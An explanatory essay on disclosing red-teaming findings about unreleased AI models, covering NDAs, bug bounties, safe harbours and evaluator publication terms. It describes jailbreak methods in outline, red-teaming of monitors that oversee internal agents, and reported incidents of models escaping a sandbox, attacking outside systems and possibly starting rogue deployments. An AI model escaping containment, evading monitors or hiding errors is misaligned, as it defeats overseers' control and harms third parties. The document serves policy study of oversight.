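# Disclosing Red-Teaming Information about Unreleased AI Models: Public Interest, Ethics and Confidentiality

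## What is red-teaming information, and who holds it?

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system behave harmfully or fail, to find its weaknesses. The name comes from American military war games, in which a "blue team" played against an enemy "red team". CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recounts that computer security specialists borrowed the term for staged break-ins, and AI developers then borrowed it from them. Red-teaming large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly involves writing prompts, the text a user gives the model. A tester learns what the model should refuse to do, then tries different prompts until the model does it.

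Most red-teaming exercises follow four steps, which *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) identifies from interviews and observations of public events. Somebody gathers a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, invites them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyses the evidence to correct the model and test later ones. Some of the findings are unexpected. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that when OpenAI tested GPT-4o's speech feature, the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice.

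Red-teaming information is anything people learn through red-teaming a model, including the results, the prompts and outputs, how the tests were run, and how the company responded. Much of it concerns unreleased models, which the public cannot use because they are awaiting launch, reserved for the company's own staff, or shelved. While a model is unreleased, usually only the developer and its chosen testers know what the model does wrong, and most of these people have agreed in writing to keep it confidential. Whether they may disclose it anyway, and whether they should, depends a good deal on what they would reveal.

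### Six kinds of information

A rival company, an attacker and a regulator want different things from a leak. We can illustrate this with an invented developer, Larkfield, which is testing an unreleased model called Heron.

The most basic information is that Heron exists and will launch on 3 March. A competitor could use this to hurry its own launch or time a price cut for the same week. An attacker can do very little with a date. The benefit to a regulator depends on the rules it enforces, but it needs to know a model exists before it can ask questions about it. This matters most for models that will never be launched, since the regulator can't learn about them from a launch.

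Summary test results reveal more. Suppose Heron solved 14 of 20 problems in troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, where its predecessor solved 6. From those scores, Larkfield's rivals would learn roughly how far ahead it is. An attacker would learn that Heron is worth obtaining, but not how to misuse it. A regulator would have the clearest available sign that a risk has grown. Reassuring results deserve less trust than worrying ones, however. CSET points out that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does, and that any result is a snapshot of one model under particular conditions.

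Then there are the harmful prompts and the raw outputs. OpenAI's testers typically write down each prompt with the model's answer, a category, a risk rating and notes on how they reached the rating, as Ahmad and colleagues describe. In Heron's case the file might hold a page-long role-play prompt that gets the model past its refusals, followed by the laboratory instructions that Heron then wrote. This is what an attacker wants most. The instructions are dangerous on the page, whether or not anyone can reach Heron. The prompt becomes dangerous when Heron launches, and it may work on Larkfield's older models in the meantime. (Ethicists call a risk that arises because true information spreads an information hazard.)

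Such a prompt has a rough price. In July 2026 OpenAI doubled its reward for a "universal jailbreak" to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). A universal jailbreak is a single prompt that defeats the model's safeguards across a set of biology questions. A competitor would gain much less from the file, mainly some ready-made tests for its own models. A regulator may need to see the transcript to check a claim, but it can do that in private, and publishing the working text adds almost nothing to its supervision. The danger also shrinks once the developer repairs the flaw. Testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E found "visual synonyms" that slipped past its defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deploying the system.

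How the company ran its tests is a drier subject, and people easily underrate it. Suppose four outside experts had nine days with an early version of Heron, and none of them ever saw the version that will ship. Larkfield could still announce, truthfully, that outside experts had red-teamed Heron. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four stages at which testers may meet a model:

- an early snapshot without safeguards, which helps developers understand a model's emerging abilities but does not reflect the product the public will get
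- a version with some safeguards, such as trained refusals
- a version with safeguards in both the model and the system around it, though perhaps without the policy enforcement that comes with a live service
- the live product, which gives the truest picture, but only after users already have it

A regulator needs these details to decide how far to trust a reassuring result. A competitor would get some hints about method, and an attacker would learn which subjects nobody tested and could try those. CSET accepts security and proprietary data as understandable reasons for companies to withhold such details, but reports that participants from every background at its December 2024 workshop wanted more openness.

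Regulators and courts would most like to see what the company did with the findings. Imagine that a tester reported the role-play prompt on 10 February, a manager marked it "fix after launch", and the company kept its launch date of 3 March. That record shows who knew about a danger and when, but it contains no technical secrets and little that would help a competitor. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, focused on similar information in a letter to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, after the company admitted that its models had attacked outside systems during tests. The letter complained that the earliest incident dated from April 2026, that it went unnoticed for roughly three months, and that Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. One could make that complaint without knowing how any of the attacks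 worked. Such records can help attackers if a flaw is still open, because an attacker who reads "fix after launch" would learn that the prompt will work on 4 March.

The last category is design secrets, which include Heron's training methods, its architecture, and its weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. Testers seldom need these secrets, but an engineer running tests may have access to the weights, and an outside reviewer may see a page on the training data. A competitor would gain more from design secrets than from all the other categories combined. An attacker with the weights could run Heron on private machines, where Larkfield couldn't monitor it, and try to train it to stop refusing requests. Regulators can usually judge whether a model is dangerous without these secrets. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing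 catastrophic risks, gives a model's architecture, cost and size as examples of what outside reviewers must keep confidential. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that concern about intellectual property can be a reason for OpenAI to use only internal staff for a test.

Working prompts and model weights would help an attacker most, but a regulator can mostly do without them or inspect them confidentially. Regulators would benefit most from knowing the conditions of testing and how the company responded, information that is worth little to a competitor. This division is imperfect, and real documents often mix the kinds of information. A single transcript may contain the prompt, the model version and the date someone read the transcript. But a careful person can often remove the prompt and leave the rest, which makes it hard to defend a blanket claim that "safety testing must stay secret" or that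 all of it belongs to the public.

### Who holds it, and what binds them

Insiders, the developer's current and former employees, see the most red-teaming information and are often the only people who know what happened after a tester filed a report. Some companies share this information widely among their staff. Anthropic, for example, has committed to sharing its final risk reports, unredacted, with all staff who hold regular clearance, so many employees can read passages that the public cannot.

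Outsiders tend to forget contract workers, who are not on the developer's staff but may handle enormous volumes of raw outputs. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters would not have stopped dangerous outputs in those exchanges, but this does not show that any contractor saw one.

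Invited experts are biologists, lawyers, security researchers and others whom a developer asks to test a model in their own field. For instance, scientists examined how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. These experts know their own prompts, the model's outputs, and how long they had. They probably know much less about what other testers found or what the company decided, because the developer compiles the findings. An external tester is anyone outside the developer's staff, paid or unpaid, who gets access to a model to test it, including contract workers.

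An evaluator organisation, such as the research nonprofit METR, is an independent body that tests models under an agreement with the developer. It may see internal evidence that no individual expert would, especially in an embedded assessment, where its people get employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents. Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute do similar work. The state therefore already has what they learn, though a regulator with power to act on it may not.

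Three legal ideas govern what these people may say. The first is the non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which someone promises not to share specified information, which can be defined very broadly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) placed all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under an NDA, which covers even a harmless email about a dangerous prompt as well as the prompt itself.

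A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, whether or not the criticism reveals a secret. A former Larkfield engineer who publicly says the company does not take safety seriously may have broken such a clause, even though the statement discloses none of the six kinds of information. Anthropic has pledged not to use these clauses in ways that could discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns.

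A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Unlike the other two, it does not depend on a signature, so the owner can sue a thief who never signed anything. Heron's training recipe clearly qualifies. It is much less clear whether a test result or the "fix after launch" memo does.

### Four ways out

Red-teaming information most commonly becomes public through the developer, usually in a system card, which is a report on a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, gives results from pre-deployment tests, including tests of the model's abilities in chemical and biological weapons and in automated AI research. But developers normally write system cards for a release, so a model that is used inside the company and never released may not have one.

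Anthropic partly filled that gap in 2026 with periodic risk reports. Under its policy, these cover an internal model when the company determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, and at a minimum when it uses the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The report of 14 August 2026 described an internal model called "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quoted the company as writing, "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally." Staff were already using it heavily. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that their uses included writing software and generating training data. For many internal tasks, Anthropic judged Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" over Mythos 5, until then the most capable model it had described.

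Anthropic disclosed much more than the model's existence. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the 186 pages, highlights a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, on which Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a broader capability index, about a month's progress, which led thezvi to guess that Anthropic had not given it the full range of general skills. These results were presumably of interest to competitors. Anthropic also disclosed failures in its own process, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (roughly, models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It also said it was less confident than before in part of its assessment,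 because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

That is a lot for a company to volunteer, and thezvi, who was at first sceptical of such reports, was moderately reassured, assuming that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. Readers have no way to check that assumption. Anthropic decides which internal models the report covers, and it may redact material for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. It told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory models it does not intend to release, including Model 2. The report also covered only the period up to 15 July, a month before it was published.

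In publication by agreement, an evaluator organisation examines a model, or the developer's claims about it, and publishes its own assessment on terms agreed with the developer. Those terms may let the developer decide whether the findings are published at all (prior approval) or only remove specified sensitive details (a redaction right). In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), a response to Anthropic's report of February 2026, METR wrote that on the original evidence alone it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, though more evidence had come in since. METR also asked for larger and better surveys of how Anthropic's staff use the models. Neither the disagreement over the original evidence nor the request for better surveys appeared in Anthropic's report.

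Information can also go to an authority, such as a regulator, a legislator or the police. Sometimes the developer sends it, as Anthropic did when it answered the first questions from Casar's office, and sometimes an insider or a tester sends it without asking the developer. If a regulator kept the material confidential, it could receive Larkfield's whole file on Heron, including the prompts, without helping attackers or competitors.

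The remaining category is unauthorised disclosure to the press or the public. A disclosure is unauthorised if the developer has not permitted it, but that alone does not make it unlawful. It may also be a protected disclosure, which means the law forbids retaliation for it. Protection depends on who reveals the information, what they reveal and who receives it. An engineer who sends the "fix after launch" memo to a regulator without Larkfield's permission is far more likely to be protected than one who posts the role-play prompt online, also without permission. The first engineer might not be protected if the memo went to a newspaper instead.

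## What do agreements with individual red teamers keep secret?

Outside experts usually have to sign a contract before testing an unreleased model, and companies seldom publish these contracts. The fullest source is OpenAI's post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), whose appendix contains excerpts from the company's agreements with outsiders who assess its models before launch. The excerpts use different names for the parties, so they probably come from at least two contracts. OpenAI calls these people third-party assessors and distinguishes their work from red teaming in the narrow sense of stress-testing safeguards, so an invited red teamer may sign a different agreement. The other main source is bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Anthropic lists what participants in its bounty may and may not disclose, and OpenAI summarizes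 its own rules in one sentence.

The companies selected all of this material themselves, and they have a reason to publish the clauses that make them look good. Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI may use different terms. Contract workers may also be under different terms, since they may have signed with a staffing vendor and never seen the developer's own agreement.

### What counts as confidential

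OpenAI's definition covers any information about the company, its products or its research that a tester picks up through the work. It also covers the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Suppose Larkfield used the same wording for Heron, and a virologist wrote a page explaining why Heron's laboratory instructions would help a beginner. That page would be confidential, even though most of the reasoning came from her own training. She couldn't show the contract to a journalist either, which helps explain why outsiders know so little about these contracts.

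The definition excludes information that is already public through no fault of the tester, information she rightfully gets from someone free to share it, and anything she can show she already had. Her existing expertise is not confidential, but she would have to prove that a particular insight predated the test.

OpenAI's rules for its biology bounties are shorter but not much narrower. The blanket NDA clause in its GPT-5.5 bounty repeats one in OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) word for word, which suggests that it is a standard term. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, has more detailed rules. Without Anthropic's permission, participants may not reveal any jailbreak ("even resolved ones"), the test questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models, or almost anything else about the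 programme. These restrictions apply even though the programme mainly concerns models that the public can already use, and they continue after the company repairs a flaw.

Anthropic lets participants reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, though they may not name anyone else. The excerpts from OpenAI's agreement include no such permission, and a tester who has promised to keep even the contract's terms secret would be wise to ask before adding the work to a CV. Letting participants mention that they took part can also benefit the company. Under Anthropic's list, an expert could confirm that she had tested its safeguards but couldn't add that she had too little time or that the test questions were poor, so her name would make the test seem more credible than she thought it was.

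There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse, and that testers who see a model early may gain an unfair lead in research or business. Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks has four scores, one of which measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique that is already public gets the top score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity on this scale.

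The danger of misuse is a weaker argument for secrecy about jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. In the same document, Anthropic cites the long-held view among security specialists that responsible publication of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. A model's users, unlike software users, don't need to hear about a flaw to get the repair, because the developer can repair the model for everyone at once. But other developers would like to know whether the jailbreak works on their models too, and they won't find out from the tester unless Anthropic agrees. The danger of misuse also can't explain why a tester should keep quiet about how many days she had for testing.

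### Publication, ownership and duration

Under OpenAI's excerpts, a tester may use her work for non-commercial research and teaching if she discloses no confidential information and OpenAI first approves the text in writing. OpenAI describes this as a review for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and points to several assessments that organisations published afterwards, including METR's report on GPT-5. But the printed clause sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and doesn't limit its grounds for refusal. Although a check for accuracy is harmless if the dispute is about a number, it is less so if the tester calls a flaw serious and the company considers it minor.

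OpenAI used similar terms in 2023, when it recruited biologists, lawyers, political scientists and other specialists for its Red Teaming Network, a pool of paid experts it could call on to test particular models. It told applicants that joining would not stop them from publishing their own research, but that projects often came with NDAs or could stay confidential "for an indefinite period". Some members might work only five to ten hours in a year, so an expert could be bound to secrecy indefinitely for a few hours of paid work. OpenAI also said it had published many red-teaming findings in system cards and blog posts, which is somewhat reassuring, but it chose which findings to include.

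Ownership of the prompts and outputs has little effect on whether a tester can publish them. Under OpenAI's clause, the tester either keeps the right to use the work for research or gets that right back through a license from OpenAI, but she needs approval to publish in both cases. Anthropic's bounty terms are more one-sided. Participants need permission to publish jailbreaks they invented, while Anthropic may use, store, share or publish whatever they submit, indefinitely and without owing them anything further.

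One of OpenAI's excerpts ends confidentiality two years after the tester receives the information, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they are trade secrets. By then, few people might still use the model she tested. Between August 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI moved its biology bounty from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 and then to GPT-5.6. OpenAI could also keep test results confidential for longer by treating them as trade secrets, though a tester could dispute that. Anthropic's published bounty rules give no end date.

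### Reports to authorities, and penalties

OpenAI's excerpts permit disclosures that a law or court order requires, but the tester must try to limit what she discloses and must let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This exception would cover a tester who responded to a subpoena, but not one who contacted a regulator voluntarily. Anthropic's summary lists no exception for disclosures to authorities, though the NDA itself may contain one. Statutes can override a contract's restrictions on such disclosures. Whether a court would enforce these terms is a separate question.

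Penalties for breaking these agreements are harder to document. OpenAI published no clause on damages, and Anthropic doesn't state in its bounty rules what happens to a participant who breaks them. A company could presumably sue for breach of contract, but a tester may worry more about smaller losses, such as losing the reward, their account or the next invitation. OpenAI promises never to make an assessor's payment depend on the results, which removes one pressure to report good news but wouldn't necessarily help an assessor who published without approval.

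### A flaw found under embargo

Larkfield plans to launch its AI model Heron on 3 March. Ines, a virologist, is one of four outside experts who get nine days with an early version. Her contract contains an embargo, which requires her to keep everything about Heron confidential until its public launch. On 10 February she reports a role-play prompt that gets Heron to write dangerous laboratory instructions. She doesn't know that a manager has marked the problem "fix after launch".

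Until 3 March, Ines can discuss the flaw with Larkfield and keep asking what the company has done about it. She can publish what she already knew about AI and virology. If her contract resembles Anthropic's bounty rules, she can also mention that she took part in the testing. But she can't warn the public that Heron has a serious flaw, even if she leaves out the prompt, because the flaw's existence is confidential too. Even a hint such as "I'd wait before trusting Larkfield's next model" arguably breaks her promise. If she suspects that the prompt works on a rival's model, she can't share it with the rival. Unless her contract has a wider exception than OpenAI's, volunteering the finding to a regulator would also break it, although the law might protect her.

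The embargo ends on launch day, and Ines may then describe the prompt, Heron's answers, the nine days and the date of her report. The contract also no longer stops her from posting the working prompt before the flaw is fixed, but doing so would be reckless. She could instead announce that she reported a serious flaw three weeks before launch, and withhold the prompt until Larkfield fixes it.

The launch would let Ines publish much less if Larkfield had used OpenAI's wording. OpenAI's definition of a non-public model includes any version or snapshot still unreleased when the tester wants to publish. Ines tested an early snapshot and Larkfield launched a later one, so her results would stay confidential. One of OpenAI's excerpts lets academic papers include results from the generally available version but requires written approval for results from other versions. Ines would have to find the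 flaw again in the launched product. If her prompt still worked there, she could write about it, though another excerpt would require approval even for that. If Larkfield had fixed the flaw by then, the public might never learn that it had existed.

She probably still couldn't reveal that she had reported it on 10 February, since her dealings with Larkfield were part of the confidential work. Strangely, the launch could free her to publish the prompt, the most dangerous thing she knows, but not to disclose how the company handled her report, which is what a regulator would most want to see.

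Suppose that Larkfield cancels the launch and gives Heron to its own engineers, much as Anthropic did with Model 2. The embargo was supposed to end at launch, so Ines's promise never expires. OpenAI's wording has a similar effect, because a model stays non-public until the general public gets it, however many employees use it. Her finding matters less now, since strangers can't send Heron a role-play prompt. But if she had found that Heron hides errors in the code it writes, the finding would be especially important inside a company that uses Heron to write its software, and her promise would still keep her from disclosing it.

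She could speak if Larkfield gave permission. She could also repeat anything Larkfield published about the flaw, as Anthropic published some of its own failures in its August 2026 risk report. If her agreement had a two-year limit like OpenAI's, she could speak once it expired, unless the finding counted as a trade secret.

A small change to the agreement would avoid this problem by ending the embargo at launch or twelve months after the test, whichever came first. Larkfield could keep the right to remove working prompts and technical details. It might object that competitors would hear about a model still in development. That is a fair reason to negotiate the number of months, but not to let the embargo become permanent by accident.

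### Testing without an agreement

To check whether her prompt works on the launched version of Heron, Ines would need an ordinary account. This would put her in the same position as the many researchers who test released models without signing an NDA. They don't need a company's approval to publish, but they have accepted its terms of service, which often forbid the prompts that a red teamer needs to write. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found such prohibitions at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the image-generation company Midjourney, among others. They also knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". Suspensions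 without refunds can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

It's unclear how common this is. Longpre and colleagues withheld most details to protect the researchers involved, and based their wider account of fear and self-censorship on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They acknowledged that this sample excluded people who had been too worried to begin, so it may understate the problem. It may also overstate the problem, because the people in it had run into the rules and wanted them changed. They also noted that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

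Their remedy was a safe harbour, a promise of protection for people who follow stated rules. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue good-faith researchers under its terms of service or American laws against hacking and bypassing digital locks. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and it would hear appeals and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect privacy, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. These promises would not protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

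One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answered that protection would depend on a person's conduct, which a court could examine afterwards, so someone who misused a jailbreak would gain nothing by calling it research. That answer works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a company can take months to decide whether to sue but has to decide whether to suspend an account while the suspicious prompts are still arriving. The proposal therefore also let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and answer for any misuse.

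It matters just as much who judges whether a researcher acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved the final decision for themselves, so a researcher's protection depended on the company she was criticising. For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition of a legal safe harbour was that companies give up this sole discretion.

If companies accepted the proposal, a researcher with no contract could publish a jailbreak after about 90 days, while a participant in Anthropic's bounty might never be free to discuss the same one. In return, the participant gets paid and has clear permission to test.

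### What companies have adopted since

Before the proposal was public, OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbour to some academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained ambiguous. OpenAI's security bounty rules protect research on model behaviour, but the company does not pay for jailbreaks. The rules also require researchers to keep security vulnerabilities confidential until OpenAI authorises their release, which it "aims" to do within 90 days. They do not state that researchers may publish if OpenAI takes longer.

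Other companies were slower. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a ready-made safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. The listed commitments do not include keeping researchers' accounts open. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance advises companies not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively. Companies must opt in to the AI safe harbour, whereas HackerOne enables its older safe harbour for ordinary security research by default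 in new programmes.

HackerOne's announcement named Anthropic as a customer but named no adopters of the AI safe harbour. In the May 2026 policy for its public security bounty, which HackerOne hosts, Anthropic still reserved "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith. The policy's record has an empty field for the AI safe harbour, which gives no sign that Anthropic adopted it but doesn't prove that Anthropic declined it. Anthropic also wrote that it fully supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities publicly, but asked them to wait for its written confirmation, with no deadline. The bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks, which Anthropic asks researchers to report by email.

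OpenAI made a similar distinction when it opened a public bounty for AI safety problems in March 2026. The program accepts, for example, attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent, if they work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). It excludes jailbreaks and directs researchers interested in them to private campaigns, such as the biology bounties, where they must sign an NDA before they can be paid.

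Developers could offer more without waiting for legislation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that they publish explicit permission to test, open reporting channels for many kinds of harm, and promise not to retaliate against researchers who find flaws. Only researchers who followed stated rules would be protected, and the protection would cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits. Even a generous safe harbour of this kind would do little for Ines before 3 March. Longpre and colleagues designed theirs for publicly released systems, and until Heron launches, she can test it only through Larkfield, under the contract she signed.

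## What may independent evaluators publish?

Ines was one expert among four and had little hope of changing Larkfield's contract. An evaluator organisation has more bargaining power, because developers want its name on an assessment and it can refuse a bad offer. Even so, METR used to accept arrangements that required it to submit certain evaluation reports to the developer for review and approval, which let the developer block publication after seeing the findings.

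In 2026 the terms began to shift from this kind of prior approval to a redaction right, which lets the developer dispute only a report's contents. How much evaluators gain depends on what the developer may cut and whether readers learn of the cuts.

Developers can set such terms because they control access to their unreleased models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations and labels all the work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models "Partnership". The label is "No company involvement" for the work on DeepSeek and Qwen, models that anyone can download.

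### The Frontier Risk Report

METR departed most clearly from prior approval in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose, METR wrote a single public report.

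That report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't make one hard to shut down. METR's agreements with the companies "did not give them the right to approve this industry-level publication". METR sent them a draft as a courtesy a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

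The companies no longer had a veto over the report, but they kept a good deal of control. Each could still veto the use of its own non-public facts, and METR let them "exit silently from the pilot at any point" before they approved the use of any such facts. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have left without being mentioned in the public one. The four named companies evidently stayed, but a reader can't tell whether a fifth began the exercise and dropped out.

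METR noted a company's redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it called "a subjective judgment call". It acknowledged that companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that the text did not mark these removals. If one of those details had been that a manager ignored a warning for a month, METR might have left the gap unmarked because it could reach the same conclusion about rogue deployments without that detail, but a regulator would have wanted to know.

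METR described the pilot as an improvement that was "not designed to provide robust accountability", which seems right. METR called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public. It had tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026, and its website lists an exercise for August to October. It isn't clear whether companies could still leave that exercise silently, or whether METR flagged more of the redactions.

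### Evaluators inside the building

In the pilot, METR depended heavily on what the companies chose to send it. In an embedded assessment, evaluators can check what they are told by questioning staff and comparing written accounts with the systems themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases with very different terms.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic red-teaming some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. An Anthropic employee had proposed the work. The researcher found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about, one of which it fixed within 24 hours of hearing about it. METR published an account that month, with some sensitive information redacted, and also used the findings in the Frontier Risk Report.

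The published results included good and bad news for Anthropic. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher had defeated existing monitors with modest effort, but it would be very hard for current models to do the same. Anthropic acted quickly on the problems, but METR's public account described no formal procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix them.

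The assessment at OpenAI followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, went to OpenAI to investigate how the agents had behaved. They planned to work there for two days but worked there for six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to clear up questions and limitations in earlier drafts.

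METR and Redwood had six days to investigate, which was short for an incident of that size, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The terms of publication gave OpenAI more discretion than one might expect after such a public failure. It could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms, so METR and Redwood could be certain of publishing little beyond that description.

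OpenAI doesn't appear to have used this power fully. The report published on 26 August described its methods, evidence and limits on access, and explained how much the redactions mattered. But Hugging Face had been attacked and the public was waiting for an explanation, so a heavily censored report would have embarrassed OpenAI. A company hosting a routine assessment that nobody had heard about would face much less pressure, and the same clause would let it remove almost everything.

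### Proposals for better terms

In a paper published in September 2026, Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, considered four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. A statement alone may mislead, because readers could take a company's participation as evidence that its practices are sound. They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, with the supporting evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations that the company has not yet addressed.

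Under their proposal, the developer would see each report before publication and could correct factual errors. It would have a "narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information", but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction was material to its conclusions. The developer would publish its own response, saying which recommendations it would adopt, when, and why it had declined the others.

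Publishing a serious finding does little good if nobody acts on it, so the paper also proposes an escalation path. A named senior employee responsible for safety would receive the findings and answer for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a comparable body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that also failed, the evaluator would take particularly serious concerns to an appropriate government body, possibly in a largely unredacted report. The paper calls this last step a high-priority extension, not a starting recommendation. While assessments remain voluntary, a company that feared such a report could decline to host evaluators.

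The paper discusses an exit clause because of the same worry. The clause would let a developer block publication of the findings but not hide the purpose and dates of the assessment. Charnock and colleagues thought this might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but they ultimately favoured guarantees that developers cannot block publication. Even the exit clause would improve on METR's pilot, since the public would learn that an assessment had started.

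Evaluators asked for "full editorial control" in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September with more than 100 signatories. The letter sets stricter disclosure requirements than the METR pilot. It says that evaluators should explain how they worked, what they found, how much access they had and what terms they agreed to, and that companies should help them do so. Ines, whose contract kept its own terms secret, could not have met these requirements.

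The letter also says that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. It says companies should bring in several organisations and let them report how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees. Such reporting could be awkward for developers, because a report that a company's own engineers disagreed with its safety claims would damage the company even if no technical secrets were disclosed.

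Another evaluator, Apollo Research, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, with public reports of the results. This might make it harder to withhold an unfavourable result. If Larkfield had publicly claimed that Heron's safeguards worked, it would struggle to argue that a finding that they did not work was a trade secret.

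### What became of the September promises

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with continuing access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators employee-like access too. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that evaluators still had no uniform rules.

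Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its assessments without prior approval, but Anthropic may ask for limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

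UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a term that the earlier pilot lacked. METR may tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the information itself. A company that knows the evaluator can object in public has a reason not to ask for unjustified redactions.

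These terms apply only to the highest of three levels of access, and METR was the only evaluator at that level when the report appeared. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can also publish without approval. At the lowest level, groups such as SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, carry out narrower reviews and still need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. The approval requirement therefore covers some testing for biological risks, where an unfavourable result could matter a great deal. A narrow right to remove dangerous details would address the risk of careless publication, even in biology, where it could arguably do the most damage.

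It's too early to judge how the new terms work in practice. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It described both as external reviews, as it had similar reviews earlier in the year, so the two reviews don't by themselves show what METR can publish from inside the company.

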